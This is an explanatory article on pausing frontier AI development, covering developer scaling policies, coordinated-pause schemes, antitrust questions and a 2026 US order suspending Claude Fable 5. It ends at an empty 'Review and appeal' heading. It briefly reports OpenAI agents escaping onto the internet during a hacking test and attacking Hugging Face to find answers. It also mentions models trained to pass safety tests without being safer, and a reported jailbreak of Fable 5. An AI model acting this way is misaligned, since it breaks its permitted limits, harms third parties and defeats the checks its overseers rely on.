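# Pausing AI Development: Existing Mechanisms, Accountability, and the Problems of Starting and Ending a Pause

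## What a pause in AI development is, and why it is proposed

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, temporary stop to a specified kind of AI work: training a new model, testing it, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to the public. Campaigners made the idea widely known with an open letter in March 2023, but the letter did not bring about a pause. In 2026, AI developers asked governments to help build the means to slow or stop the work, and some halted parts of their own. Most proposals pair a pause with accountability, which here means that people outside a company can learn what it decided and why, and can make it answer for the result.

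The debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### The stages of development

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data and acquires its basic abilities. This stage takes the most money and time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Reinforcement learning (RL) runs follow, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training software rewards success, making the successful behaviour more likely. In internal deployment, the company's staff use the model for their work, including AI research, and release then gives customers access.

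These stages overlap, so pausing one can leave the others running. A company may be pretraining one model while it runs RL on a second and its engineers write code with a third. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, but continued its smaller-scale research. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. By its own account in *Research acceleration* (2026), it let some other workloads resume under stronger controls.

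A developer can also rule out a single use of a finished model. Under an experimental waiting period, which Business Standard described in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic does not use a newly trained frontier model in research on its successors for 14 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and wants a regulator to be able to block the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

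The effect of a pause depends on which stage of development it stops. If a government blocks only release, the developer still has a capable model that it can use, out of public view, to help build the next one. A company that stops only pretraining can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

### Pause, pacing, ban and recall

Pacing means slowing the rate at which the most capable systems advance, without stopping all work. Daniel Eth, an AI safety commentator whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Pacing in that sense would limit a future acceleration, and many people would not notice a slowdown.

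A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes close, because it sets no end date and its conditions for lifting the ban are demanding. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Its signatories included five Nobel laureates, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

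A pause on training does not affect products already on sale. It differs from a product recall, which withdraws something customers already use but does not by itself affect the next model in training. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its proposal did not cover systems already on the market.

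Because the word covers so much, any proposal needs five answers before anyone can judge it:

1. What sets the pause off? The trigger may be an incident, a test result or a missing proof of safety.
2. What does it stop, and what may continue?
3. Who decides: the developer, a regulator, a court, a group of states?
4. Who checks that the work has really stopped?
5. How does it end? A pause may run out on a date, or last until somebody shows that a condition holds.

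*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on automated research, contains a shorter version of this list, in which a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

### The argument for building the means to stop

Supporters of a pause want both a decision to stop AI development and "pause capacity", which is the legal, technical and organisational means to carry out the stop, show that it is real, and restart development.

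1. Mistakes cost more as models become more capable. A weak chatbot that goes wrong gives a bad answer, while an agent that can find and exploit software flaws can break into another company's systems.
2. Automated research shortens the time to react. If AI systems do more of the work of building AI, the next and more capable model arrives sooner after people notice a problem with the last one.
3. The means to stop take time to build. A company can halt its own training run quickly, but a halt that binds its rivals needs agreed triggers, inspectors, and methods of confirming that everyone has complied.
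4. Developers and governments therefore have to build those means before they need them, and extend them as capability grows.
5. Accountability has to grow on the same schedule, since a developer that decides alone holds most of the evidence and also bears the commercial cost of stopping.

Events in 2026 give the first step some support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking skill, escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might host the answers. People who accept that risk rises with capability can still disagree sharply about how high it is now.

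Anthropic compares the third step to past efforts to verify restraint in other technologies. Governments have managed this, for example under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the inspection systems and the trust behind them took decades to build. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark makes the same point in *Import AI 468* (2026), writing that proposals to measure and govern automated research would give the industry more "pedals and sensing systems" and so make it better able to slow down in a crisis.

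The fifth step has some support from the companies it would bind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" on frontier risks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), he asks for mandatory national requirements and independent verification instead.

If its premises hold, the argument makes a case for having the option to pause, but it does not establish when anyone should use that option. Many people accept all five steps and still think a pause today would be a mistake.

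### Recursive self-improvement and the disputed premise

The second step accounts for most of the urgency and most of the objections. It relies on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own. This can happen to different degrees. At present, AI speeds up the work of people who still choose its direction. In full recursive self-improvement, no human takes part, and Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on the supply of computing power or on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say that this full form is not happening today.

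The developers' own measurements show why demand for a way to slow or stop AI development grew in 2026. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model without breaking the program. The best average result rose from about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans.

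None of these numbers measures how much faster AI improves. Anthropic admits that counting lines of code rewards quantity, and it warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting program was and is weak evidence about real training runs. OpenAI found that people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

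Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up AI development, because the parts of a process that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of building a model ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 5. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because human review of AI-written code has become a bottleneck there.

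Much therefore depends on whether AI can also automate the remaining human part, which is mostly judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. An AI judge preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' ideas won only about 20% of the time. The improvement supports the developers' expectation, but the models' results so far leave room for scepticism.

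Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the June essay had failed to persuade some outside readers. Anthropic lists a future in which the trend stalls for lack of chips, energy or a new idea, though it thinks this unlikely. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, has "a strong expectation", based on internal results that outsiders cannot examine, that the present speed could continue into recursive self-improvement. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes at length, makes the most extreme of these forecasts. He expects fully automated research to produce, at least once a day, the kind of advance that now takes three to six months. There is nothing yet to test this forecast against, but it shows what the most worried people mean when they say there will be no time to react.

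### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and might have to limit the growth of computing power. The letter said that point had already come.

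The proposal was clear on scope but gave little detail on the other four questions. Its trigger was a judgement that the field had already gone too far, but it set no test for this. Laboratories were to pause voluntarily, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", but the proposal named no method of verification. It was to last at least six months, while developers and independent experts wrote shared safety rules under outside audit, but the proposal did not make the restart depend on their finishing.

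More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some of the names were false and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied having signed and said "I disagree with its premise". No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and that their executives could not stop because they were in a "race to the bottom". The institute, which organised the letter, claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that it had started a global conversation about AI risk.

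Developers began to write about slowing down in more conditional terms. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI called for public oversight and accountability "commensurate with capabilities". It described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" to which society can adapt with ordinary policy tools, and OpenAI wanted few new rules for models roughly as capable as those of the time. In the second, superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, ordinary regulation cannot do much, and governments need to coordinate more closely. OpenAI said safety research could inform a decision on whether the whole field should slow as recursive self-improvement came nearer, but it did not ask for a slowdown.

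Anthropic went further on 4 June 2026, writing in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It said it would expect to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but argued that acting alone would do little more than change who was in the lead. Some readers took this as a call to stop immediately. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes it as an appeal to laboratories to decelerate or pause, and notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days earlier. The timing is a fair reason to scrutinize the company's motives, but it is not evidence about whether research is speeding up.

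The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), turned one company's position into a request from people across the industry. It asks Washington to back an international project to build technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The signatories say the project is needed because no company or country under competitive pressure wants to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the tools in case slowing down ever becomes necessary. They do not ask anyone to pause now.

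The list grew to 1,386 employees, including Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved under the title *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July has 1,134 entries, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI employees made up about three-quarters of these early names. These signatories were volunteers, 267 of them anonymous, so their number is not evidence of what the average employee thinks.

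Their personal comments show that they could have agreed on little more than a request to prepare. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world must slow to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks the laboratories should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks that only an international arrangement can work and that a bad one could make matters worse. Outside the official comments, Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction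 at about 40%, while Ball, who also signed, expects things to go extraordinarily well given "even moderate prudence".

### The main positions

Campaigners for a full pause want to stop development before the tools are complete. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for halting AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing. His argument rests on an estimate that safe superintelligence needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows.

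Other supporters of a pause question whether developers must wait for one another. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that once continuing is dangerous enough, stopping is rational whatever other laboratories do, and that each laboratory that stops makes it easier for the next. He acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is. He rejects the usual view, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that every laboratory might prefer a general slowdown but loses ground if it slows down alone. Senator Bernie Sanders made the same demand on different grounds in August 2026, when he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to honour their own earlier promises to stop.

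Amodei represents developers who want to pace AI development but reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His position is in tension with Anthropic's June essay, which supported having the option of a temporary pause, and with the company's own delay to pretraining. These are compatible only if he objects to halting AI development in general but accepts that one company might stop one stage of its work. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety problem will take to solve and whether a domestic slowdown would be enough.

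A third group wants neither. Some expect ordinary progress and see no need to slow it. Others accept that AI will help to build AI and worry more about who controls it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduced, told Anthropic that if it wanted to slow self-improvement, the laboratory with the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access. Howard does not want the slowdown. He would make self-improving AI available to as many people as possible, because a leader that keeps its best model for its own research both advances the frontier and widens the gap in power.

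## Developers' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Before developers asked governments for the means to slow down, several had promised in writing to stop on their own. These promises are if-then commitments, which require a developer to stop work if a model reaches a specified capability and specified safeguards are not in place. A developer sets out its commitments in a frontier safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires.

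Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic names a dangerous capability, such as significantly helping a person with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it at intervals. The first version set the interval at three months. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened it to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). A model that reaches the capability threshold needs a higher grade of protection, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters on the model's answers, checks on users who ask for exemptions, and tighter security. Anthropic had to stop if it could not supply the required protection in time.

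These promises depend on tests, which became harder to interpret as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in its public log of revisions that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

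### What Anthropic dropped

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence of the original commitment, in which Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. That sentence contains no condition about rivals, but by version 2.2, of May 2025, the policy included one elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause under which Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and it committed to disclosing the overall level of risk and pressing the US government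 to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

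It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
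- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own protections match theirs, as far as it can judge.

Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and at least one has weak protections, which is also when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a given situation exists, and will have to use its judgement.

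Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether work goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must also approve. Anthropic must get an outside review only when its published risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

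Anthropic's later revisions in 2026 kept its refusal to commit to pausing unilaterally but changed other details. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a more precise threshold for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain would rise from 9 times (3 × 3) to 81 times (9 × 9).

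Anthropic's main stated reason for giving up its promise to pause is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, reports a further reason. Because reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This is a serious defect, but an outside tester with no stake in the result would weaken that incentive and leave the promise intact.

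### The clauses at other developers

Other companies wrote frameworks after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers pledged to publish them. Twelve did so, but six that had made the pledge, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the pledge.

The assessment came from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The researchers judged only what the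 frameworks promised, so the scores don't reflect good practices a company left out of its document or promises it broke.

One criterion is whether the developer has a clear policy of putting development on hold until it has sufficient safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had the highest score, 50%, and the other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, got 25% or less. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it includes credit for a promise that the company has since withdrawn.

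Each of the four had a different weakness:

- OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches its Critical level of capability, the higher of two tiers, but does not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training, but used looser language about models it had already deployed.
- Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could cancel the duty.
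- xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

OpenAI's clause is firmer than anything that earned Google DeepMind its score, and OpenAI also describes more fully who decides. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership takes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse it. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, it replaced the names of three internal councils with a mention of an "appropriate governance function". The revision also lets the company justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose, and OpenAI has a similar clause. If every developer measures itself against the others, one company lowering its standard allows the rest to lower theirs.

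The frameworks also provided little of the information needed to decide when to pause. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past the filters. Without such targets, outsiders cannot tell when a company's safeguards fall short of its promise. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor has already put in writing.

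### Why a lone promise is fragile

Anthropic's main reason for the change has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race. Each cell gives illustrative values for the outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
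| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would have had 3 if both had paused. An unconditional promise by A to pause does not help, because B can then expect to get 4 by racing.

A conditional promise can change the result if each developer agrees to pause for as long as the other does, and each can see immediately whether the other has paused. If A races, B notices and resumes development, so A gets 1 instead of 3 and would do better to pause. But if B cannot see what happens in A's data centres, A can appear to keep its promise while racing in secret, and get 4.

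Between these extremes, whether A gains by cheating depends on how likely B is to catch it. If B has a probability *p* of catching A before A gains anything, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p* to A on average. That is less than the 3 A gets from pausing only when *p* is above one third. This threshold depends on the invented payoffs, and it would be higher if A gained a head start before being caught. Anthropic's two remaining commitments have the same difficulty, because both require evidence about competitors that the company doesn't expect to have.

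Penalties for racing could also change the developers' choice. In the table, racing always brings a developer exactly 1 more than pausing, so a penalty of more than 1 would make pausing the better choice even if the other side races. That penalty could be a fine or the danger itself, as in Geoffrey Irving's case for stopping alone. The table also assumes that a pause is all or nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026 without a binding promise from the others, which suggests that a short or partial stop harms a developer less than the 0 in the table implies.

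### Coordinated pausing

A plan for a joint stop had existed since September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that the discovery of a dangerous capability at one company should stop related work at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not deploy it. The developer also halts work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and holds back related research.
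3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally with a third party overseeing the investigation.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

Unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 open letter, this one has a specific trigger and can happen repeatedly. However, Alaga and Schuett leave open the hardest definitions, which are how dangerous a capability must be and which other models count as similar. A narrow definition of "similar" would let most of the industry continue, while a broad one would stop everyone because of one company's result. Developers also cannot restrict access to a model they have already put online for anyone to download.

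They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who allows the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
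| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to start and the closest to what developers already did in 2023, but a single company that ignores the pressure to pause could cause severe harm. A contract adds penalties, though a developer can break it and pay. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the payment to revenue. In terms of the payoff table, this is an attempt to make racing cost more than it earns. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that pausing should eventually become a legal duty. Only a legal duty gives a democratically legitimate body a say in the decision, but laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them.

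The mutual auditor has access to every participant's models, so it can tell each developer, at least to some extent, whether the others have stopped. The arrangement also creates new incentives for abuse. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back, and where several auditors use different tests, a company that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Any developer might train its models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that no empirical evidence supports the scheme's benefits. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this shows support for the principle, not that developers would keep to a joint pause.

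### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to stop making a product can look like a cartel. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between companies, and EU law makes them void. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and a court may not accept the public benefit of an agreement as a defence. Alaga and Schuett do not claim expertise in this area of law and do not decide whether a pausing agreement would break it.

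They suggest several ways to lower the risk. Each developer could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. When a company reports a dangerous capability, it could avoid mentioning its own plans or encouraging others to stop. An auditor could pass on the warning so that the developers never talk directly. Participants should not fix prices, limit output in a way that lets them profit, or retaliate against companies that stay out.

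The first two suggestions take away much of what makes a joint pause work. A developer that is not allowed to tell its rivals what it will do cannot offer to stop on condition that they stop too, so it can only promise to pause alone. Separate contracts with the same auditor would keep that condition without direct contact between rivals. This is a practical argument for that version, though a court could still treat a set of matching contracts as a single agreement. Governments can reduce the legal uncertainty further. They could grant a limited exemption, as they have in other industries on matters of public importance, or order the pause themselves, so that there is no agreement between the companies.

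### What a revisable promise is worth

Without a contract or a law, a developer can change its promise at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this was always true. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

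There is a reasonable case for promises of this type. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards will matter, and a developer that cannot correct a bad rule may start to interpret it so loosely that it has no effect. A written target also gives staff a deadline, which Anthropic counts among its policy's past successes. Outsiders can hold the company to what it has published. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, admissions that make sense only in light of a published rule. Legislators can also build on the text. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

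Critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company will want to revise it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that if Anthropic had meant its commitment to depend on other developers, it could have written that from the start. The commenter read the old text as unconditional and so considered the change "massive". xAI's record supports the general worry. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

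Stelling and colleagues contrast these unexplained changes with Anthropic's, which the company explained publicly at length. An explanation lets employees, customers and legislators judge the decision, but it does not give them time to contest it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a revised policy the day it takes effect, with its board's approval and after consulting the Trust. With a fixed notice period, the company could still change its policy, but others could respond before the old promise lapsed.

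## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

If a developer can rewrite its own promise to stop, a government that wants it to stop needs the power to order it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export-control law governs what American companies may send abroad, but by that night no customer anywhere could use either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

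### From release to return

Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model in April only to selected companies and agencies, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), they were to use it to fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

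Officials contacted Anthropic three days later, on a Friday. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the call came at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to talk Anthropic into withdrawing the model. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

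The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require a worldwide shutdown, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained under the original order until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable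 5*, 2026). The order had been in force for 18 days, and Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days after only three days on sale.

### The government's reasons

Amazon researchers prompted the order by reporting a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious incentive to exaggerate.

Officials gave at least three reasons why the report justified a shutdown. One told Axios that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after he declined (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says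 Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Each explanation implies a different end to the suspension. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, Anthropic could only wait. If the problem was one flaw, a repair would be enough. If the concern was foreign intelligence services, the danger might last as long as the model was on sale. Lutnick made none of these a condition for lifting the suspension. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reports that he imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" and did not explain why it was necessary.

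Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is right, officials reversed their decision within days, and the public still does not know what new evidence besides the Amazon report persuaded them.

### An export without anything leaving the building

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department has often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

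Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most detailed legal account, identifies two sources of authority in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22(b), lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in specified countries.

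Lawyers questioned whether either provision covered what Anthropic was doing. Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy of the model. Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers. Customers abroad sent questions and received answers, and the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat such remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

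The government could reply that access to a model could amount to a slow transfer of the technology itself. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. When a company in the United States gives a foreign national the machine-readable form of a program, the regulations do not count this as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

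A separate problem is that the people affected did not match the stated danger. The regulation concerns military intelligence services in a limited set of countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own office and a Russian intelligence officer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government than most commentators and finds its authority plausible. In his analysis, some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattacks. To ban all foreign access on that basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not filter out such answers, which was the fact in dispute. He also points out that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

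### Review and appeal

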